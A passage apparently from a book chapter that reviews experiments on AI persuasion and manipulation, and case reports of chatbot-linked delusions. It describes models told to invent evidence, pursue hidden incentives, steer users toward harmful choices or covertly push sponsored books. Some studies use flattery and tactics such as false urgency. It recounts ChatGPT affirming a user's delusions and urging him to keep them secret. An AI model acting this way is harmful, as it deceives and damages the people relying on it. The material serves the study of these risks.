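The margin of error for each lead is about 1.5 points either way. AI moved opinions by 12.9 points on average across the three experiments, and by 13.9 points in the first two.

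The last row comes from the second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

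A few people might be far more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI. Someone with only about 20 conversations can score very high by luck, so the method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, but this could underestimate someone who really is exceptional. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If all the humans had been as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

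AI is therefore a superhuman persuader in one setting, short typed conversations with strangers about public policy. The canvassers and debaters were among the best people anyone could realistically recruit for such a test, but the task differed from their usual work. Canvassers normally use their voices and faces, and debaters try to win over judges. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests that typing may not have put the humans at much of a disadvantage. They also caution that AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The Unification Church's recruiters spent days befriending their guests, and the experiment does not show that AI would have beaten them.

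### Speed, length and facts

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this difference explained the result, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length.

Controlling the length was difficult because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the planned conversations already completed, the new target was

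(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 halfway through, the target for the remaining conversations becomes (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words, which would bring the model's final average down to 51.

The slower, briefer AI did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about ±1.6. Its conversations had as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, so the number of turns does not explain why the unrestricted AI won.

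The restriction reduced how much information people received. An automated system counted about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation with the unrestricted AI and about 12 with the restricted one. People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points, and they found the restricted AI more humanlike. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

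The number of claims probably does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies a rise from about three to about four and a half. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only matched their persuasiveness. The debaters may have chosen better facts or used them more skillfully. Shorter messages also leave less room for explanation and examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of facts from the effect of everything else in a long reply.

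A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and contained an average of 37 claims, or roughly one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent reading and replying. Nobody could check them at that rate. People could barely tell when the claims were inaccurate, and the correlation between their impressions and the fact-check was just 0.05. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

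This seriously limits the vigilance that Sperber and Mercier describe. Listeners can compare a claim with what they already know, but most people don't know, say, how much tourist income a museum would lose by returning its exhibits.

### Making a model more persuasive

The information strategy came from an earlier and much larger project, the British experiments that Simon used as an example of a 10-point effect. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 42,357 people, counted as 76,977 participants because some took part more than once. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made AI persuasive.

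Larger models did somewhat better, with a gain of about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Post-training, which developers use to shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the open models' effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that one small model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version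 of GPT-4o. People with modest resources could therefore build a strong persuader without a leading company's model or its safeguards. But the method added only 0.6 points for models that large companies had already post-trained.

Instructions mattered too. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Two techniques recommended by psychologists, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

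The same instruction made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. For GPT-4.5, the instruction lowered the share from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, and 30 percent of its claims were rated inaccurate in fact-checking, compared with 16 percent on average.

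Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing so many claims, not the reason the claims persuade. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, too, the models that made the most false claims were not the most persuasive.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford calls the way these models persuade "good news for human rationality". He has a point, since open vigilance is supposed to make people change their minds when they hear relevant evidence. But if about seven of the 22 or 23 claims in a conversation are wrong and the listener can't tell which, the same openness makes them as likely to accept the errors as the facts. The experiments therefore show that people are easier to persuade than the belief that healthy minds resist manipulation suggests,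 but they don't measure how much of the effect was manipulation.

### How many people moved, and who they were

Hackenburg and colleagues do not report how many people changed their opinion because of the AI. Nobody can observe this directly, but a calculation that is not in their paper gives a minimum.

The AI's average effect was 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. If the most it moved anyone in its direction was *m* points, the share of people it moved that way must be at least 13.9/*m*, because the average effect cannot exceed that share times *m*. Since *m* cannot exceed 100, the AI must have moved at least 13.9 percent of people in its direction.

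That minimum assumes that everyone who moved went from complete opposition to complete support, and that everyone else did not move at all. If nobody moved more than 50 points, the AI moved at least 28 percent of people. If nobody moved more than 30 points, it moved at least 46 percent. If the AI pushed anyone in the opposite direction, these minimums would be higher.

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human groups. Some of them would have changed their answer anyway. But the software assigned partners at random, so the 16.5-percentage-point difference between AI and humans means that roughly one opponent in six must have ended in support only because the partner was an AI rather than a human. Some of these switches may have been small, since someone who goes from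 45 to 55 crosses the midpoint without changing much.

The researchers divided participants into 49 subgroups, based on 14 characteristics, to see whether particular kinds of people accounted for AI's advantage. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. Any of the other four may have been too small for the researchers to detect an advantage.

The subgroup results show that AI's advantage over humans is widespread, but they cannot show that all subgroups are equally easy to persuade. If AI moved lonely people by 20 points and humans moved them by 15, while AI moved everyone else by 8 and humans by 3, AI's lead would be 5 points in both groups, even though the lonely people were much easier to persuade.

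Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly affected AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to increase their support. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the characteristics as demographic, political and psychological, but their article names no diagnosis or other measure of mental health. In the larger 2025 project, the models also received up to nine facts about each person, including age, education, ideology and trust in AI, but nothing about mental health. This information made the models less than half a point more persuasive. The small gain suggests that different people don't need very different arguments, but a minority could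 still be easier to persuade with any argument.

Neither project can therefore test directly whether healthy adults were persuaded. The minimum of 13.9 percent does not settle the question either, because it is below the 29 percent of people who receive a diagnosis at some point, the benchmark used in the research on terrorists.

The 2025 project's larger effect on opponents is more informative. In its most persuasive combinations, AI moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 26.1 points. If only 29 percent of them had responded, matching the share of the public with a history of mental disorder, each would have had to move 90 points. Only someone who would otherwise have ended at 10 or below has that much room on the scale. Unless people with such a history were far more common in the sample than in the public, many people without one must have moved. Counting everyone with a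 history also overstates how many are currently unwell, since many people with a past diagnosis have recovered.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

People can change their opinion without doing anything about it, so it matters whether AI can also get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

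The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. Since each person either signed or didn't, the conversation led at least about one in five people to sign in the second experiment.

Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it. The chatbots seem to have worked more by prompting sympathizers to act than by getting opponents to act against their views, so the effect is weaker evidence of manipulation than its size suggests.

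Facts also mattered less for getting people to act. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested, at 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques produced the most, at 23.7 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. They had only 15 groups to compare in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a persuader who is good at changing opinions may not be good at getting people to act, and the contest over policy opinions could not show whether AI would beat humans at both.

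Hackenburg and colleagues ran that test in their fourth experiment, using a cause the professionals knew well, the charity Save the Children. The canvassing firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a control chatbot, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

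AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or nearly 15 pence more per person, and was more than three times as effective. In an earlier version of the analysis, AI's lead was 10.8 points, but the share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with AI than with the canvassers, so much of that lead came from larger gifts by people who would have given something anyway.

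Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, though Claude had instructions to use only one of them. The biggest difference was in helping people plan how they would act. Participants found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so its advantage here was not limited to supplying facts.

The result shows that AI's lead extends to decisions about real money, but it doesn't show that the lead extends to decisions that could ruin someone. The donors were giving part of a small windfall to a well-known charity, not emptying a savings account. They knew where the money was going, and few would have regretted the gift.

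### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone from the four experiments to answer the same questions again. For the opinion experiments, this was typically 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

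Much of this fading seems to happen early. In the 2025 project, people retained only 36 to 42 percent of the original change a month after talking to GPT-4o. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs that Costello and colleagues found lasted better, with no significant return after two months. This may be because people keep hearing both sides of public debates such as immigration, but rarely hear new arguments for the particular conspiracy theory they have given up.

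The fading is evidence against the idea that one conversation with a chatbot can permanently change most people's politics. It is less reassuring when people decide soon after the conversation, as most scam victims do, because the effect doesn't need to last a month.

The setting may also have made people easier to persuade. The researchers paid participants to concentrate, and people might not do so outside a study. Participants lost nothing if they accepted a bad argument about the pension age. People seem to be more vigilant when a false belief could hurt them, so the same arguments might have less effect on a decision about their own pension.

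However, each person discussed a given proposal with the AI for only 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. Claude's declining influence in the quiz suggests that people can learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them, but the quiz questions had right and wrong answers. Someone who talks to a chatbot for months about politics or their own life may never get such clear evidence that it is unreliable.

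## AI that argues for false answers or harmful choices

Most of the experiments in which chatbots changed opinions or raised donations were about policies with no right answer or causes that many people were glad to support, so they could not separate manipulation from honest persuasion. To measure manipulation, researchers need to instruct an AI to push people toward a wrong answer or a worse option.

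### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. In the first two experiments, people got only 49 percent right, no better than guessing.

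Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to defend an assigned answer and allowed to invent evidence. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned from the first four, and in it the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

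In the third experiment, each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. On that question, the adviser therefore always argued for the wrong answer. After each conversation, half the students were told the correct answer and the others got no feedback. The table shows how many of the 203 students who talked to the adviser gave up their correct answer.

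| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

When nobody told participants who had been right, an adviser's record made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded. The adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 10 percentage points more people than the one that had been right, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). The 38 percent doesn't measure how often people accept good advice, because even the adviser with a perfect record argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

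The choice of the fifth question also affects the numbers. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback either, Jones and colleagues picked a question that the participant was unsure about, with an average confidence of 23 percent. The adviser persuaded 90 percent of people if it had always been right and 89 percent if it had always been wrong. But people who are nearly guessing will often change their answer for no particular reason. If *c* is a person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of such a switch as

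(1 − *c*) / 2.

The rate expected by chance is about 39 percent at a confidence of 0.23 and 2.5 percent at 0.95. The adviser did about 50 points better than chance with unsure participants and about 35 to 45 points better with confident ones. The 48 percent result is nearly as strong as the 89 percent result and more worrying, because these students were sure of their answer and right.

Feedback made people respond to the adviser's record. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded only 21 percent, which is not clearly above chance, while the one that had always been right persuaded 67 percent, compared with 38 percent without feedback. Participants had good reason to trust the accurate adviser, but that trust made them easier to mislead the one time it was wrong. Romance-baiting scammers exploit the same reasonable trust in a good record when they let a victim withdraw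 a small first profit.

Feedback also gave less protection to people who were unsure. In the first experiment, where everyone got feedback, the adviser that was always wrong still persuaded 61 percent of people on a question they felt unsure about, compared with about 40 percent expected by chance. Yet those participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

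Some of this effect might be deference to a machine. To measure that, Jones and colleagues gave other students in the third experiment a one-line hint from an AI assistant, which named an answer without giving reasons. Hints persuaded 17 percent of people and conversations persuaded 42 percent, so most of the effect came from the conversation.

In the fourth experiment, adults from an online research platform talked to either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. When the adviser argued for a false answer in the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 63 percent of people. Human advisers, who had no training and often didn't know the answer themselves, persuaded 33 percent. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is more persuasive than skilled, informed humans.

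### What protected people, and what did not

Participants in the first three experiments also completed a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. One of its ten parts measures need for cognition, a willingness to put effort into thinking. The adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation in this score. Someone who scores higher than 84 percent of people would therefore be about 8 points less likely to give in than someone who scores higher than only 16 percent, a difference of two standard deviations. That is modest protection against an adviser that persuaded 84 percent of people in the first two experiments.

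When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, scores on the full questionnaire also predicted who would give in, again by 3.9 points per standard deviation. The link was weak and inconsistent within each experiment, and need for cognition accounted for most of it. The questionnaire separates people too poorly to identify a vulnerable minority in advance.

Expertise protected people even less. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers and were more confident in them, but the adviser persuaded them just as easily. Only 3 percent of these self-ratings were "advanced", however, so the result is weak evidence about professional physicists.

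Confidence protected people mainly when they were right. Among people whose first answer was correct, the estimated chance that the adviser would talk them out of it fell from 82 percent at 50 percent confidence to 60 percent at 90 percent confidence. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the chance that the adviser would correct them fell only from 83 to 77 percent over the same range. This fits Mercier's account of open vigilance, since people who knew something about a question seem to have recognized some of the bad arguments. But people can't rely on their confidence, because 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

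Rejecting a falsehood also did not seem to make people suspicious of its source. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, when the adviser disagreed with students, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it argued for the truth and 48 percent of the time if it argued for a falsehood. Yet by the fifth conversation, the adviser that had given bad advice was at least as persuasive as one that had always been right.

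### Steering people towards a worse choice

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could sway people's choice between two imaginary index funds. One fund was strictly better, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Participants had to set up a savings plan with one of two providers (University of Bayreuth, 2026). When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also swayed people's choices, but significantly less.

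An AI can also mislead people through the documents it finds. *The Illusion of Choice*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a decision aid that drew on planted sources and had hidden instructions to reframe the evidence. In a simulated task with known right answers, this lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The accuracy of AI agents deciding on someone's behalf fell by up to 28 points.

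Shopping involves a more familiar conflict of interest, because a shop may earn more from some products than from others. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles. Software designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, usually without telling the participants. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues asked them whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones.

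| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were in fact sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. The chatbot format alone made little difference, since 22.4 and 26.8 percent are both close to the 20 percent expected from random choice. The effect came from the instruction to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models.

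As with Mercier's toothpaste advertisements, following the recommendation did little harm to any one customer, even if the shop had much to gain. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. About two-thirds of participants swapped their book for a dollar when given the chance, however they had shopped, so most did not value their choice very highly.

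Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books were sponsored and offered them the dollar again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points from about 35 percent, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it changed their mind. Salvi and colleagues take the fact that the rest kept their book as a sign of genuine conviction. These participants may also have kept it because it was a good book, regardless of why the chatbot recommended it.

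### An assistant with a hidden incentive

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more clearly harmful choices in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to work through financial or emotional problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first version was designed to help the user. The second had a hidden incentive to steer the user towards a harmful option. The third had the same incentive and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

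Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a person shopping for a fitness tracker could choose a suitable model, one that showed the typical signs of an online scam, one over budget, or a cheap one with a costly subscription. In the emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the harmful options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

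In the revised paper, Sabour and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of favoring a harmful option with the odds among people who talked to the helpful assistant.

| Assistant | Financial problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden incentive | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Hidden incentive and strategies | 7.96 | 5.71 |

If 20 percent of people favored a harmful option after talking to the helpful assistant, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise this to about 57 percent, and an odds ratio of 7.96 to about 67 percent.

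These ratios compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. The helpful assistant moved some people towards the best option, so the manipulative assistants probably caused less harm than the ratios suggest. The participants also imagined themselves in somebody else's situation, with that person's needs and budget already written out. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that the scenarios were hypothetical and the stakes low.

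### Policy, money and health in three countries

Google DeepMind has run the largest set of experiments on manipulation by AI. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies with 10,101 people, one each on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a policy proposal, divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or compared two fictional food supplements. The researchers randomly assigned each person to

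- a chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics;
- the same chatbot with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and orders not to deceive people or make things up;
- a set of cards with one-sided arguments and no chatbot.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to biased text. The table shows the percentage of people who changed sides, among those who started on the side the chatbot or cards argued against. It also shows the percentage of all participants who used some of their bonus to back their decision.

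| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Changed their preferred fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Changed their preferred supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Staked their bonus on their investment plan | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Paid for a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

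The chatbot had its largest effect on financial decisions. The odds that people would change their preferred fund were 3.4 times as high after talking to the manipulative chatbot as after reading the cards. The odds that they would stake their bonus were only 1.5 times as high, though this was the only one of the three money outcomes with a statistically significant increase. On policy, about 40 percent of people agreed to sign a petition after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 34 percent after reading the cards.

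The money outcomes are weak evidence of harm. The bonuses were worth a few dollars at most, and the campaign group always matched the view the participant held at the end. Staking a dollar on your own investment plan shows confidence in it, and people who had spent longer discussing their plan may have felt more confident whatever the chatbot recommended. Both funds were also reasonable choices for some people, unlike the worse fund in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

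On health, the chatbot outperformed the cards only when instructed to manipulate, and only at changing people's preference from one supplement to the other. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews by people who had supposedly tried the supplements, and may have seemed more trustworthy than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

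Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit money on policy and health, but their existing beliefs grew stronger less often. Akbulut and colleagues combined the people who talked to a chatbot with those who read the cards, so these comparisons do not show whether Indians are easier or harder for AI to manipulate. The totals would differ in the same way if Indian participants donated more after reading anything.

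Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants about their understanding of AI, attitude to it, financial knowledge and appetite for risk. Any of these could change how much the AI influences a person, but the published results are broken down by topic and country, not by these measures.

### Hidden goals mattered more than manipulative tactics

If manipulation depended on special psychological tricks, as many people believe, companies could make chatbots safe by training them not to use the tricks, and people could protect themselves by learning to spot them.

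Akbulut and colleagues had another AI search the policy conversations for eight such tricks, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The chatbot used at least one in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's views on policy. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, which were among the most common tactics, and more in those with attacks on an out-group or attempts to make people doubt the sources around them.

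A chatbot may appeal to fear or guilt when a person is already resisting, so these correlations do not prove that the tactics backfire. The count is also imprecise, because the AI that searched the conversations was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but matched human judgments only 57 percent of the time on difficult ones. The two chatbots' equal success is better evidence, because Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to them.

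The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests the same. The assistant with a list of psychological strategies had no clear overall advantage over the one with only a hidden incentive. With roughly 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage, and the strategies may have given the assistant some advantage on financial problems.

Salvi and colleagues found that the bookshop chatbots seldom invented facts. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and described the others briefly and flatly, or with many caveats. Their treatment of the other books was the best predictor of a sale. A customer who checked every statement might find nothing false, because the bias lay in what the chatbots emphasized. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o had similarly misled people with mostly accurate claims.

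Of the tactics Jones and colleagues counted, flattery had the strongest link with success. When the adviser flattered people in its first message, their odds of adopting its answer were about 2.5 times as high. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, but they accounted for how strongly each person disagreed at the start. This makes it less likely that the link arose only because the adviser flattered people more when they were already starting to agree.

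### Noticing the manipulation

Most people in these experiments did not notice they were being steered. Only 22 percent of the customers who used the openly persuasive chatbot and 15 percent of those who used the covert one reported any bias. Customers who did notice the openly persuasive chatbot's bias identified the books it had favored with 80 percent accuracy, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all. Similarly, between 76 and 87 percent of the people who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative assistants considered them helpful.

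Telling people about the conflict of interest did not solve the problem. A warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of customers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but more than half still chose one. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the drop could be due to chance, or the warning and labels may have helped by as much as 12 points. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot steered people just as strongly when participants knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

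The students in Sagarin and Cialdini's research also learned little from a general warning, and became more resistant only after they saw that a fake expert had fooled them personally. Feedback may have worked for a similar reason in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Customers can learn from a label that a shop has a motive to mislead them, but not that they have just believed something false.

### Were the participants healthy?

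Whether these results refute the immunity claim depends on who took part. Jones and colleagues studied mainly psychology undergraduates, Salvi and colleagues e-book readers, and Akbulut and colleagues crowd workers. None of them describe screening for mental disorders. Sabour and colleagues, for ethical reasons, excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was having treatment for one.

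The experiment by Sabour and colleagues is therefore the closest of these to a direct test of the immunity claim. It used random assignment, its participants reported no disorder, and an AI that tried to mislead them changed their preferences substantially. Some participants may have had a condition that they did not know about or did not mention, but very many would have to have had one to explain effects this large. A better test would add a clinical interview, a group that receives no advice, and real consequences.

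The bookshop study provides less direct evidence. The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points over the search page, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so it must have changed the choices of roughly 39 percent of people or more. That is more than the 29 percent benchmark for lifetime diagnoses of mental disorder. Unless disorders were much more common among these readers, the chatbot must have swayed some people who had never had one.

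The immunity claim is therefore very hard to defend for decisions that matter little to the person making them. The minority claim is harder to test because it concerns serious harm, which no ethical researcher would inflict. These experiments can only show whether anything predicted who was easier to sway, and the predictors were weak. Sabour and colleagues linked low self-esteem to worse financial choices in the first version of their paper, but they tested many traits in a small sample, so one such link could easily appear by chance.

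People would probably be more careful with a decision that could ruin them. Jones and colleagues did not pay the students for correct answers, and the students had little reason to defend their views about billiard balls. But rewards for accuracy do not guarantee resistance. In the earlier quiz experiment, people earned money for correct answers and still followed Claude more often than they followed human persuaders.

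Being careful also helps less when a person has no way to find out what is true. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study stopped trusting a bad adviser on questions they knew something about, but only because the researchers told them the right answer within minutes. People who follow a chatbot's pension advice may not learn for decades whether it was right, and those who ask it whether a friend has treated them badly may never find out.

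## Delusions that develop in long chatbot conversations

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who came to believe they were prophets, resistance fighters or mathematical geniuses after weeks of talking to an ordinary commercial chatbot. In the experiments on false answers and harmful choices, the chatbots misled people because researchers had told them to, but nobody had set out to persuade these people of anything. Some of them lost jobs or marriages, and a few died by suicide. These cases can help test the minority claim because the harm was serious.

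A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also include hallucinations and disorganized thinking. In a delusional spiral, a person grows more confident in a false and often outlandish belief over long chatbot conversations. Newspapers often call this "AI psychosis", but that is not a diagnosis, and some people in a spiral never become psychotic in the medical sense. Spirals are not manipulation in the strict sense, because manipulation, like other persuasion, involves an attempt to change someone's mind. They are still relevant to whether a healthy adult can resist a source that keeps confirming something false.

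### The Danish student

The clearest case in someone with no psychiatric history involves a Danish man in his twenties. His psychiatrist published an account of the case in August 2026. The man had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, including work on his master's thesis. Roughly three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the newspaper Weekendavisen.

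He began writing to the chatbot much more. Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots in a force as old as the universe. He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas and connected them to news events. It also urged him to keep them secret from people who would not understand, much as high-control groups discourage members from sharing doubts with outsiders.

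His family noticed a marked change about eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He saw a psychologist a few times and seemed to improve slightly, then got worse. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament, until the security service asked him to leave. When he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department.

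He agreed to go into a closed ward but soon became agitated, and the doctors detained him and sedated him against his will. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies kept affirming that his ideas were real. On the fifth day he went home at his own request. He later said that he had still been psychotic but had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after leaving, he had no delusions and understood that he had been ill, although he never took the prescribed antipsychotic. After seven months he had no symptoms and was working full time.

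He had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked more about it. Its part in his illness became known about six months after he left hospital, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases abroad and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log and settled on a diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

The man had no known lasting vulnerability. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and medical tests found nothing wrong. He had friends, a girlfriend and a close family, so he was not isolated when the delusions began. But he was under a lot of strain. He had a thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising regularly. Lack of sleep can trigger mania, but it probably mattered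 little here. His smartwatch recorded around eight hours of sleep on most nights of the trip, though his family thought he was sleeping less than usual.

He started using the chatbot intensely about a month before his family noticed a change, which fits the idea that it contributed. However, writing and talking much more than usual can be an early sign of mania, so he may already have been falling ill when he uploaded the diary. Nobody can know whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT, though he is certain he would not have, and his psychiatrist agrees. A man in his twenties under that much strain might have become manic anyway and built his delusions around something else.

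### Other cases, and what "no history" means

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old American woman who had never been psychotic. She worked in medicine and knew from her studies and her job how language models work. After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began to ask GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him. But during another sleepless night it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced she could communicate with her brother.

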